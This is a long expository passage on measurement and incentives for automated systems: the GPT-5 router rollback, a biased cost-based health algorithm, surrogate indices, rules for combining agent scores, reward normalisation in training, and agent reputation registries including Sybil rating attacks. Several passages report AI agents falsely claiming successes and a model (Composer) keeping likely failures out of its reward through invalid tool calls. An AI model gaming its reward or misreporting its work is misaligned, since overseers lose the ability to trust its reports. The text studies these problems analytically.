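A user who switches to the reasoning model after a poor answer suggests that the router chose badly, but few users had the habit of switching. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the router raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. The low starting figures do not show whether the other free users were content with the fast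 model or had never heard of the reasoning model.

Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that, after the launch, users missed the older models and resented their loss of control. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for paying customers and said it had fixed buggy routing. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who studies such routers, told Goldman that perfecting one can be as hard as building a recommendation system as good as Amazon's, which takes years. In September, OpenAI began testing a safety system that could move emotionally sensitive messages to models designed to handle them with extra care, according to a statement by its head of ChatGPT that Willison (2025) reproduced.

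On December 11, 2025, four months after the launch, OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. These users could still select the reasoning model manually, and Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give the reason as "to maximize choice". The company also told WIRED that, according to user feedback, free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience.

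An anonymous source, whom The Decoder describes as familiar with the situation, gave WIRED another explanation. The source said the router had reduced the number of daily active users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. This is not OpenAI's own explanation, and it includes no figure for the drop. Gizmodo inferred in *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* that the change would also save money, which is plausible given how much the router had increased the use of expensive models.

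All three explanations could be true. People who dislike waiting may complain, come back less often, or both. If the anonymous source is right, managers withdrew a router trained on signals about answers because of the number of daily users, a business figure that OpenAI did not name among the training signals. It is reasonable for a company to track daily users, since people who stop coming get no answers. But the number falls by the same amount whether someone leaves because the answer was wrong or because it took three minutes.

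Users notice a delay immediately but may never find out that an answer was wrong, so their reactions tend to favour speed. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of its GPT-5.2 reasoning model because it saw that users preferred faster responses. It described such adjustments as part of continuing experiments to balance speed against quality.

For users who lost the router, the December change also ended the special routing of messages that showed signs of distress. OpenAI justified this by saying that the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, now scored better on safety benchmarks. It relied on automatic checks here rather than users' reactions, which would have been a poor guide because someone in distress may well prefer the reply that helps them least.

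By June 2026, the fast model could again pass complex requests to the reasoning model automatically, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, and users could turn this off. In August, OpenAI announced a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the default for free users. Luna's "Think" button makes the same model reason for longer instead of switching to a stronger one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*. OpenAI replied that Luna was still better than the previous free default. With GPT-6, which reached ChatGPT in October, OpenAI lets users choose how much the system thinks, within the limits of their plan.

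### Cost as a stand-in for need

Models can also be trained to predict business figures. American health systems use algorithms to find patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm at a large academic hospital. The researchers had its inputs, its predictions and the patients' later health records, which outside researchers seldom get. Their main sample, from 2013 to 2015, was 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital automatically marked patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score for enrolment, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

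The programme was meant for people in poor health, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. It did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

However, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research on the likely reasons, which include trouble with transport or time off work, less trust in the health system, and doctors who treat Black patients differently. Because less money was spent on their care, Black patients had to be sicker to reach the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. The researchers simulated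 replacing healthier White patients above that cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically marked group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The study examined a trained model rather than an active feedback loop, but a feedback loop would not have fixed the problem. Each additional year of cost data would have helped the model predict cost without improving how it ranked the sicker Black patients. Every new version would have passed a release check based on the accuracy of its cost predictions.

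Changing the target greatly changed the share of Black patients selected. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way, each to predict a different target, and compared the patients each placed in its top 3%. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of these patients were Black. The share was 21.0% for avoidable cost, meaning emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% for the number of active chronic conditions. The patients chosen by the last model accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those chosen by the total-cost model. That loss of accuracy on spending seems small for a programme intended for the sick.

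Human review helped much less. Doctors had the final say on many enrolments, but they were choosing from a list already ranked by a poor measure. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. With this target, the excess illness among Black patients compared with White patients who had the same score fell by 84%. Predicting an event such as death or readmission instead of cost would not automatically have been fairer, because Obermeyer and colleagues note that judging hospitals by these events penalises those that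 serve poor or non-White patients.

### Early signals for late outcomes

The health system used cost because cost was easy to count. Other operators use an early signal, which researchers call a *surrogate*, because the outcome they care about arrives too late. Cancer trials, for example, often measure tumour size because it can take years to learn whether a treatment helps patients live longer.

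A single early signal can easily mislead, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a prediction of the late outcome:

index(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*]

*Y* is the late outcome, *S* the early signals and *X* what is known about a person beforehand. E stands for the average, so the index is the average late outcome among people with the same early signals and background. Researchers estimate the index from older records that contain both the early signals and the late outcome. The effect of a new treatment is then the average index among people who received it minus the average among similar people who did not.

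The imaginary lender could use this method to estimate, after three months instead of a year, whether text-message reminders improve repayment. Its old records show that 95% of borrowers who made their first three monthly payments on time repaid in full, compared with 40% of the rest. In a trial, reminders raise the share who make those payments on time from 80% to 90%. Predicted repayment therefore rises from 84% (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40%) to 89.5% (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40%).

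The estimate is valid under three conditions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: among borrowers with the same recorded characteristics, it is as good as random who gets reminders.
- *Surrogacy*: once the lender knows a borrower's characteristics and early payments, knowing whether she got reminders tells it nothing more about whether she will repay. In practice, the whole effect of the reminders has to pass through the early payments.
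- *Comparability*: borrowers with the same characteristics and early payments repay at the same rate in the trial as in the old records.

Now suppose the lender drops the reminders and cuts the first three payments to $1 each. Almost everyone pays on time, say 98%, and the index predicts 93.9% will repay in full. But the borrowers are no more able to afford the rest of the loan than before, so the true figure stays near 84%. Early payments used to predict repayment because they showed who could afford the loan, and a $1 payment doesn't show that.

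Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks on informative adverts may predict purchases, but a clickbait advert attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Also measuring how long visitors stay on the website would reduce the error. Test scores can lead to the opposite mistake, understating the benefit of smaller school classes, which may improve skills that raise later earnings but don't fully show up in the scores.

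The lender could not have found its mistake from the first three months of data. Athey and colleagues prove that no one can test the core requirements of all three conditions together when the trial contains no late outcomes and the old records don't show who received the treatment. They could check their method only because they had nine years of results from a California job-training experiment. They set aside the late results from Riverside and predicted them from the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data, using the relationship between early and late results in three other places. The predictions came close to the real long-term effects, and for employment the standard error was also 35% smaller.

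That is encouraging evidence about job training, but surrogates are less reliable for learning systems. The training programme was a fixed treatment designed to help people find work. A learning system tries many behaviours and keeps the ones that raise its measure, including any that work like the $1 payments. A surrogate that was valid for last year's policy may therefore fail for the policy the system has learned since, and the operator can find out only by continuing to collect the late outcomes. That means waiting longer than most technology companies do in their experiments, the majority of which run for two weeks or less, according to an industry discussion that Athey and colleagues quote.

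## How are quality, correctness and other dimensions combined into one record?

An operator that measures several things about each decision needs a rule for combining them to get a single answer, such as which agent should get the next job or how training should change a model's weights. For example, if code is readable but fails a test, the rule determines how much the failure counts against it. People who agree on every measurement can still disagree about how much it should count.

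### Five rules and two agents

Suppose a registry lists two coding agents. Correctness is the share of an agent's jobs that pass their tests, and quality is the average rating, from 0 to 1, that reviewers give its code. Agent A scores 0.95 on correctness and 0.60 on quality. Agent B scores 0.75 and 0.95.

A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. A *product* multiplies the scores together, and a *minimum* keeps only the lowest. A *pass mark* rejects every agent below a set level on one dimension, and the remaining agents are compared on the others.

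| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.775 | 0.85 | B |
| Product | 0.57 | 0.71 | B |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.75 | B |
| Weighted sum, 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for quality | 0.88 | 0.79 | A |
| Pass mark of 0.9 on correctness, then quality | 0.60 | rejected | A |

The fifth option is to store the scores as a *vector*, a list of numbers, and never combine them. The record then shows that A is right more often and B writes better code, and the reader has to choose between them.

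With weighted sums, the higher-ranked agent changes when the weight on correctness passes about 0.64. A registry that raised that weight from 0.6 to 0.7 would reverse the ranking even though neither agent had done anything differently.

The rules differ in how far strength on one dimension can make up for weakness on another. With equal weights, ten points of quality always offset ten points of correctness. The product is zero if either dimension is zero, and a small improvement raises it more on the weaker dimension. Under the minimum, B gains nothing by improving its quality score, because correctness is its weaker dimension. Under the pass mark, B could have perfect quality and still lose. That makes sense when wrong code is worthless however readable it is, but the rule also treats a correctness score of 0.89 the same as one of 0.10.

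Economists have a formula that covers several of these rules at once. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, use it in a simulated labour market where AI agents bid for work. If *q* is an agent's reputation and *x* is its price as a share of the client's budget, its score is

*U* = [(1 − *w*)*q*^*ρ* + *w*(1/*x*)^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

The weight on price, *w*, is 0.4, and *ρ* determines how easily a low price can compensate for a poor reputation. The formula is a weighted sum at *ρ* = 1, becomes a product with the weights as exponents as *ρ* approaches 0, and approaches the minimum when *ρ* is very negative. Chiu and colleagues use the product in their main experiments and also test *ρ* = −0.5 and *ρ* = 0.5.

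The choice of *ρ* can decide which agent gets hired. Few clients would have an opinion about *ρ*, even though many would care about the result. If one agent with a reputation of 0.8 bids 80% of the budget and another with a reputation of 0.6 bids half, the cheaper agent wins narrowly under the product, by 0.97 to 0.96. At *ρ* = −0.5, the agent with the higher reputation wins by 0.95 to 0.89.

Rules can also contain mistakes. *DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that hires only AI agents above a reputation threshold and then ranks them by a mixture of reputation and cost. When an agent's work falls below the standard for a task, the agent loses reputation equal to its current reputation times the work's score times a penalty coefficient. With a reputation of 0.8 and a coefficient of 0.5, an agent loses 0.20 for failing work that scored 0.5, but only 0.04 for work that scored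 0.1. The accompanying text describes a steeper fall for worse work. An error like this is easy to miss because the formula still produces believable reputations between 0 and 1.

### The compromise that a weighted sum never picks

A third agent, C, scores 0.83 on correctness and 0.78 on quality. It is more correct than B and writes better code than A, so neither beats it on both dimensions. Many people would choose it as a compromise. C also ranks first by minimum score, with 0.78 against 0.75 for B and 0.60 for A. It ranks first again if agents must score at least 0.8 on correctness and are then ranked by quality.

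Agent C never has the highest weighted sum. Agent A scores higher than C whenever the weight on correctness is above 0.60, and agent B scores higher than C whenever that weight is below 0.68. These ranges overlap, so at every weight A or B, or both, score higher than C. On a graph with one score on each axis, C lies slightly below the straight line from A to B, and only points on the outer edge can have the highest weighted sum.

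The *Pareto front* is the set of options that nothing else beats on every dimension. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) explains that weighted sums with fixed weights provably miss the parts of the front that curve inwards, and applies this to language models trained on several rewards. Its remedy is to change the weights during training. Non-linear rules such as the product could reach the missing compromises directly, but they cause problems in PPO, a common training algorithm. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy, and *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this limit doesn't account for weights that shift from one batch of data to the next. Engineers therefore have a practical reason to keep using weighted sums in training, but that reason doesn't apply to a registry that only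 ranks agents.

### Combine first or average first

A registry's designers also have to choose whether to combine the scores for each job and then average the results, or to average each dimension over all jobs and then combine the averages. Suppose half of an agent's jobs score 1 for correctness and 0 for quality, and the other half score 0 for correctness and 1 for quality. The agent averages 0.5 on each dimension, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25. Multiplying the scores for each job first gives an average of 0, because no job was both correct and good.

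Another agent might do half its jobs perfectly and fail completely at the rest. Its averages are also 0.5 and 0.5, and their product is also 0.25. A registry that stores only averages would list the two agents as identical, although this one delivers usable work half the time and the other never does. A weighted sum would not distinguish them even with full records, because it gives both agents 0.5 whether the scores are combined before or after averaging. The registry needs the scores for each job and a non-linear rule for combining them job by job.

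Researchers call averaging first *scalarised expected returns* and combining first *expected scalarised returns*. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that averaging first is more common in reinforcement learning with several objectives, and that the order doesn't affect what a system learns if the combining rule is linear.

The right order depends on who bears the outcomes. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) compares a policy that averages 1.5 units per step on each of two objectives with one that averages 1 unit on each. The first has higher averages, but its combined value is zero in every run. It would suit someone who runs the policy many times and can pool the results, like a factory that makes left shoes one day and right shoes the next. It would not suit a medical treatment, because each patient goes through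 it only once and can't pool results with other patients. Most decisions about people resemble the medical case. If one borrower gets a fair interest rate but rude service, and the next gets polite service at a terrible rate, the first gains nothing from the second's polite service.

An operator can also combine the scores at every step within a job. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) recommends this when a combination is bad whenever it occurs, for example when a system should never be in two conditions at once. A robot may be safe if it moves fast and carries hot oil at different times, but an average over the whole job would not show whether it ever did both at once.

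### When one reward drowns out the others

In training, the combined score determines how the model changes, so a poor rule for combining rewards affects what the model learns as well as how results are ranked. Developers usually add the rewards, which works badly if their scales differ. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to use software tools, with a correctness reward that ranged from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The difference between the worst and best results is therefore six times as large for correctness as for format, before anyone has chosen a weight.

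The actual spread of the rewards matters more than their possible range. *Two is better than one* (2026) found that when training adds two rewards at their original scales, the one that varies more dominates, and the other loses influence in proportion to the difference in spread. On a set of school mathematics problems, a model trained this way peaked early and then got worse. When the researchers first *normalised* each reward by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread, accuracy reached 73% and stayed near that level.

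Liu and colleagues identified another problem, which arises after the rewards are added together. A widely used method called GRPO compares each attempt's total with the average for the same task, as in Composer's training, and then divides the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. For example, a model might make two attempts at a task that has two pass-or-fail rewards. If one attempt earns neither reward and the other earns one, GRPO gives them −0.71 and +0.71. If the second attempt earns both rewards, the results are the same, because the difference and the standard deviation both double, so the model gets no extra encouragement to earn both.

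Their alternative, GDPO, normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. The two attempts then get −0.71 and +0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and +1.41 in the second. A final step rescales the totals across the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Over five training runs of a small model on the tool-use task, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of outputs with the correct format was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. When GRPO was run without dividing by the standard deviation, accuracy stayed about the same, but the model never learned the format.

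Even with matched scales, weights may not produce the priorities the operator wants. Liu and colleagues also trained a small reasoning model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right, and in a similar run a smaller model learned to keep its answers short within about 100 steps while its correctness fell. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to competition problems by less than 1.5 percentage points, and the difference became clear only at a weight of 0.25.

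It worked better to set a pass mark, so that the model earned the length reward only for correct answers. Accuracy with GDPO on the competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%. The share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the 85.6% before training. Changing the weights also began to have a predictable effect. Under the pass mark, short wrong answers no longer earned the length reward, whereas without it they would earn some at any positive weight.

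Separate normalisation also has drawbacks. Dividing each reward by its own spread gives even unimportant rewards a similar influence to the rest, so with five rewards correctness may supply only about a fifth of the signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from failed training runs, describes four attempts with GDPO or variants of it, none of which beat a simpler baseline. One ran out of memory and another was unstable, so the failures are weak evidence against the method itself. But *What Broke & Why* concludes from them that secondary rewards should count only once the answer is correct, which matches Liu and colleagues' own result.

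### A score that fades

Unlike a training program, a registry that rates agents gets its ratings one at a time from strangers, some of whom may be careless or lying. In 2002 Jøsang and Ismail proposed the *Beta reputation system*, which keeps the same two counts as Thompson sampling, *α* for good results and *β* for bad ones, and uses *α*/(*α* + *β*) as the reputation. Chiu and colleagues use a version of it in their simulated market.

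So does Cairn, a platform that Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*. AI agents look up a tool, data source or other agent in Cairn before using it, and rate it afterwards. Each rating has a score *s* from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless) and a weight *w* for the strength of the evidence, such as 1 for direct use and 0.5 for looking without using. Both counts start at 1. When a new rating arrives *t* days after the last one, Cairn first lets the old evidence fade:

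*α* ← 1 + (*α* − 1) · 2^(−*t*/3)
*β* ← 1 + (*β* − 1) · 2^(−*t*/3)

Evidence therefore loses half its force every three days. Cairn then adds the new rating:

*α* ← *α* + *ws*
*β* ← *β* + *w*(1 − *s*)

The amount of evidence is *n* = *α* + *β* − 2, and Cairn's confidence in it is *c* = *n*/(*n* + 3). The published score mixes the average with a neutral value of one half:

score = *c* · *α*/(*α* + *β*) + (1 − *c*) · ½

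Statisticians call this last step *shrinkage*, because it pulls an estimate based on little evidence towards the middle.

Suppose a new tool gets a single rating of 0 with full weight. Then *α* is 1 and *β* is 2, so the average is 1/3. The amount of evidence is 1, so confidence is 1/4. The score is 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.458, slightly below the 0.5 of an unrated tool. Three days later it has risen to 0.486. Ten such ratings at once would have lowered it to 0.18. A single angry, dishonest or flattering rater therefore has little effect on the score.

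This caution makes the score depend on traffic as well as performance. By the same formulas, a tool that gets one perfect rating every day for years never rises above 0.72, because its evidence fades almost as fast as it arrives. A busier tool with 20 ratings a day that average 0.8 settles at about 0.78 and ranks higher. Cairn returns the confidence next to the score, about 0.62 for the first tool and 0.97 for the second, so a careful reader can see that the first score rests on less evidence, but an agent that sorts by score alone will pick the worse tool.

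Chard and colleagues tested the scorer in a simulation, using 5 instead of 3 in the confidence formula to make it slightly more cautious. They averaged the results over 100 runs, and the final scores for agents that were right only part of the time came within 0.017 of their true success rates on average. However, the simulation gave honest raters perfect information about whether an answer was right. On the live platform, an automatic add-on can do the rating by having a small language model read the request and an excerpt of the result. The model's rating may be wrong, and no person checks it.

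The simulation also showed that using scores to assign work affects their accuracy. Some of the simulated agents always gave wrong answers, and the researchers used F1 to measure how well the scorer identified them. F1 combines the share of these agents that the scorer flagged with the share of its flags that were correct. When the system assigned work at random, F1 was 1.00, the maximum. It was 0.94 when the system assigned more work to agents with higher scores, and 0.07 when the system gave work only to agents with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2.

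The strict filter deprives the record of evidence, although it seems the most prudent of the three. An agent below the line gets no work, so nobody rates it, just as the imaginary lender learns nothing more about applicants it refuses. Fading makes this worse because it moves a low score up towards 0.5 but never past it, so an honest agent with an unlucky start can't climb back above the line without new ratings. The record no longer shows who the liars are, though the filter may still protect users from many of them, since F1 measures the quality of the record rather than the harm done.

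Cairn's arithmetic limits the effect of a single rating, but not necessarily the effect of a single person. When the simulation included agents that gave all their peers a zero, the scorer wrongly flagged almost no honest agents as long as the agents giving zeros were a minority. As they approached half of the population, it flagged nearly every honest agent.

### Ratings on a public ledger

ERC-8004, a much larger registry, has no such limits. It is a standard for listing and rating AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls, and it started on Ethereum in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May, about 155,000 ratings of some 34,000 agents.

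Each rating consists of a number and free-text tags for what the number measures. The standard sets no units and almost no limits, so the numbers aren't comparable. Ratings tagged "personality" average 78 and seem to run from 0 to 100. Those tagged "miner-vouch" are always 1, and those tagged "trade" are always 0. Ratings tagged "revenues" average about 1,640 and appear to be dollar amounts. Sorting by tag doesn't solve the problem, because people use the same tag in different ways. Half of the 19 ratings tagged "review" on Ethereum are 4 or lower, but a quarter are 86 or higher, so some reviewers evidently rated out of five stars and others out of 100.

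The registry doesn't publish an official score. It offers a function that returns the plain average of whichever ratings the caller selects, and a single rating can move a plain average to any value. To shift an agent with *n* ratings and an average of *m* to a target *τ*, an attacker submits the number

(*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*

The most-rated agent has 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. The registry would accept a single rating of about −155,000, which would bring that average to zero.

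Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would stop this attack but not a slower one that uses ratings of 100. Xiong and colleagues calculated how many such ratings it would take to lift each agent's average to 90. The typical agent on each blockchain needs just one, because most agents have very few ratings. A rating costs only the transaction fee, typically 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. The typical agent on Base had received only about 70 cents in payments, but that is roughly 259 times the cost of the attack. Reviewers also need no proof that they dealt with the agent, and at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came without evidence of a payment or a completed task.

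The standard forbids agents' owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. Security researchers call posing as multiple people a *Sybil* attack. Xiong and colleagues looked for such attacks by tracing which account first sent money to each reviewer and flagging groups that led back to the same source. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. A shared source of money suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, since a legitimate company might also set up accounts for its customers. The flagged groups also often behaved suspiciously, giving the same scores and tags to long lists of agents.

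Removing the flagged ratings leaves 15.8% of the rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base with no ratings. Among the agents that still have ratings, the flagged ones had raised the typical affected agent's average by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so fake ratings can be used to harm rivals as well as to promote friends.

The standard's specification warns that the plain average is open to Sybil attacks, tells callers to choose which reviewers to include, and leaves more sophisticated scoring to other services. Those services would still have to work with the same ratings. Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed units for each tag, a median or trimmed average, and a cap on how much each reviewer can contribute. An attacker has to supply about half of the ratings to control a median, but on Base the flagged reviewers supplied 92.6% of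 them. Neither a median nor Cairn's Beta counts can recover a score that reflects the honest ratings from that data. The cap would have to apply to each person or company behind the accounts, which requires identifying them.

### Multiplying success by speed, cost and audits

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, November 2026) proposes a composite review for personal AI agents that work for the same user over long periods. At regular intervals, the system scores an agent's success, speed, cost and audit results and multiplies the four scores. The result updates the agent's running reputation, which helps determine how much computing power and authority it gets next. Su argues that a review based on a single measure is structurally fragile, because an agent under pressure will find where the measure differs from what the user wants.

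Multiplying the scores has a clear advantage when success is either 0 or 1, because a failed task then scores zero however quickly and cheaply the agent failed. But the product can hide where an agent is weak. An agent that scores 0.9 on all four dimensions ends up with about 0.66, and so does an agent that scores 1 on three of them and 0.66 on its audits. Most users would want to know about the second agent's audit score before giving it access to their email.

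Su supports the case against single measures with a theorem about several checks that each have some chance of detecting a false claim of success. If the chances are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and the checks are independent, then the share of claims that are false can be no higher than

(1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…

Three independent checks that each catch half of all false claims would let only one in eight through. The theorem holds if the checks are independent and an agent caught lying loses at least as much as it stood to gain, but it applies to ways of detecting lies, not to the number of qualities in a score. Multiplying a score by speed doesn't add a check, because measuring speed doesn't show whether a claimed success is real. Two audits based on the same report from the agent detect little more than one would, because they aren't independent.

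Su's own simulation does not support the composite review either. Across 20 streams of 3,000 tasks, the full system produced 16.67 units of value per unit of cost, and 11.5% of its claimed successes were false. When Su replaced the composite with success alone, the ratio was 16.75, the false share was 11.7%, and the rate of real success stayed at 81.1%. By contrast, removing the component that matches each task with a suitable model cut the ratio to 3.56, and removing verification raised the false share to 13.7%.

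Su suggests that the composite review made no difference under these particular settings, though it might well matter under others. In the simulation, agents can cheat only by claiming successes that didn't happen, so measuring speed or cost does little to prevent cheating. Su also ran an experiment with two real language models on 60 tasks, but at most 1.7% of their claimed successes were false, which left almost nothing for a better review to improve. The claim that several measures are harder to cheat than one remains plausible but untested in this work.

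### Keeping the scores apart

Storing a separate score for each dimension avoids these problems until someone has to choose between options. Cairn stores both separate scores and an overall score. Raters can score a tool's accuracy, speed, cost, reliability, safety and two kinds of efficiency in using a language model's capacity, and users can rank tools by any of these. Each rater judges the overall score directly, using written descriptions of each level, instead of calculating it from the separate scores. How the dimensions are combined therefore depends on the rater, which is often a small language model.

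Separate scores for each dimension can show why an overall score is low. Chard and colleagues had a language model rate comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. About a tenth of the agents had low overall scores. These agents averaged 0.73 for good faith but only 0.23 for the quality of their reasoning, so they were mostly careless rather than hostile. Carelessness and hostility call for different responses, but an overall score can't distinguish them. A second language model's overall scores largely agreed with the first's, though two models can make the same mistakes.

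Records can also be kept separately for each type of work. In Chiu and colleagues' simulation, agents had a separate reputation for each kind of task. With only one kind of task, a few agents with high reputations took most of the jobs, and inequality reached 0.70 on the Gini scale, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means one agent takes everything. With 64 kinds, it fell to 0.24 because agents could specialise. The simulated agents acted at random, so the figures reflect only the effects of the market's rules.

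Vectors still need a rule for missing scores. Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research*, scored three agents on 62 tasks along eight dimensions, five for the finished report and three for how the agent produced it. Not every dimension applies to every task, so when one can't be assessed, they drop it and scale up the remaining weights. An agent that scores 4 out of 5 on two of three equally weighted dimensions, with the third missing, gets 80 out of 100. Counting the missing dimension as zero would lower the score to 53, penalizing the agent for something nobody had assessed.

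Tian and colleagues kept the separate scores, so they could check how much one dimension affected the comparison. The agent OpenClaw was the most efficient but produced the weakest reports overall. When efficiency was left out, the average lead of the best agent, Codex, over OpenClaw grew from 7.2% to 8.2%, and the third agent, DSH, increased its lead over OpenClaw from 2.4% to 3.2%. The order of the three stayed the same, which makes the ranking more credible. An operator that had stored only the totals could not have run this check, and no rule for combining scores can restore a dimension that nobody recorded.

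Dropping a missing score is fair if the agent did not cause it to be missing. But Composer's invalid tool calls kept its likely failures out of its reward. An agent that can prevent its worst dimension from being measured benefits in the same way when missing scores are dropped, and benefits even more under a weighted sum if its other scores are high. When an agent can do this, the operator has to count missing scores against it, even though this will penalize some honest agents for work that nobody assessed.

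## What does a system fail to learn when its own decisions hide outcomes?

When the imaginary lender stopped lending to the newly self-employed, it also stopped finding out whether they would have repaid. This problem is called *selective labels*. A *label* is the recorded answer, such as "repaid", that a model learns from, and only applicants who get loans receive one. Judges face the same problem, because nobody can observe whether a defendant held in jail would have returned for trial.

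The hidden outcomes often outnumber the visible ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses public files from LendingClub, an American online lender, covering 53,367 loans issued in 2012 and 337,277 applications rejected that year. Of the borrowers, 8,644 (16%) defaulted. The rejected applications, 86% of the total, have no repayment outcome. The repayment records alone are therefore consistent with any default rate among all applicants from 2%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to 89%, if none would have.

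### Ten loans

Suppose a lender earns $200 when a borrower repays and loses $600 when one defaults, so it breaks even on a group if 75% of its members repay. Market traders, 80% of whom would repay, start to apply. The lender doesn't know their repayment rate, so it lends to ten of them and judges the group by the results.

The chance that exactly *k* of the ten repay is

C(10, *k*) · 0.8^*k* · 0.2^(10 − *k*)

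where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* borrowers out of ten. Adding up the chances for seven or fewer gives 0.32. In about one case in three, then, the lender sees a repayment rate of 70% or less and stops lending to market traders. It gets no further outcomes from them, so its estimate stays where it is. Each trader it turns away would have brought in an average profit of $40.

A lender can still shut out the traders after a good start. If eight of the first ten repay and the next trader defaults, the record falls to 8 out of 11, or 73%. A lender that recalculates after every loan and stops as soon as the record drops below 75% has about a 62% chance of shutting out the traders at some point. More loans usually make the estimate more reliable, but any new default could also push the record below 75% and end the data collection.

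Now suppose the traders repay only 60% of the time, so the lender loses an average of $120 per loan. There is a 17% chance that at least eight of the first ten repay anyway and the lender carries on. This time it keeps receiving outcomes, which lets it discover its expensive mistake. If eight of the first ten borrowers and 24 of the next 40 repay, the record is 32 out of 50, or 64%, and the lender stops.

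Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021) describe the same asymmetry in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*. A lender can learn from a wrong acceptance when the borrower defaults, but a wrong refusal can go uncorrected because the lender never sees whether the applicant would have repaid. The errors that remain after years of operation are therefore likely to be refusals, and a lender can't find them by auditing its loans, because it made loans only to applicants it approved. Cairn's strictest filter left its reputation scores uninformative for the same reason.

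The example assumes that the lender can learn about traders only from other traders. In most real models, data about one group also affects the estimates for others. If traders resemble shopkeepers, whom the lender still accepts, repayments by shopkeepers will also raise the estimate for traders, and the lender may start approving traders again. Whether a wrong refusal lasts depends largely on how similar the refused people are to the accepted ones.

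### When the estimate never recovers

Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020) prove in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* that this kind of error can be permanent. They study a greedy learner, which refits its model to the outcomes it has seen and accepts anyone whose predicted outcome is above a cutoff *c*. In one of their examples, a company hires people at a cost of *c* each, and the outcome is the revenue each person brings in.

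In their model, a list of numbers *x* describes each applicant, and the outcome is

*y* = μ(*x*ᵀ*β*\*) + *ε*

Here *β*\* is the true set of weights, which the learner doesn't know. The function μ turns the weighted sum into an expected outcome, and *ε* is random noise. The loss is zero for a correct decision and, for a wrong one, the distance between the applicant's expected outcome and *c*. That distance is either the amount lost on a bad hire or the profit missed by rejecting a good applicant.

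Suppose a tenth of applicants are of one type, *v*, that shares no features with the rest. The learner starts with *n* randomly chosen applicants whose outcomes it can see, and *n*′ of them are of type *v*. Type *v* is worth accepting, but only just, with an expected outcome of *c* + *τ*, where *τ* is positive and no larger than 1/√*n*′. If *r*ₜ is the cost of decision *t*, the expected total after *T* decisions satisfies

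E[*r*₁ + … + *r*_*T*] ≥ Ω((*T* − *n*)*τ*)

The symbol Ω means "at least some fixed fraction of". The total cost rises in proportion to the number of decisions, so the average cost per decision never approaches zero.

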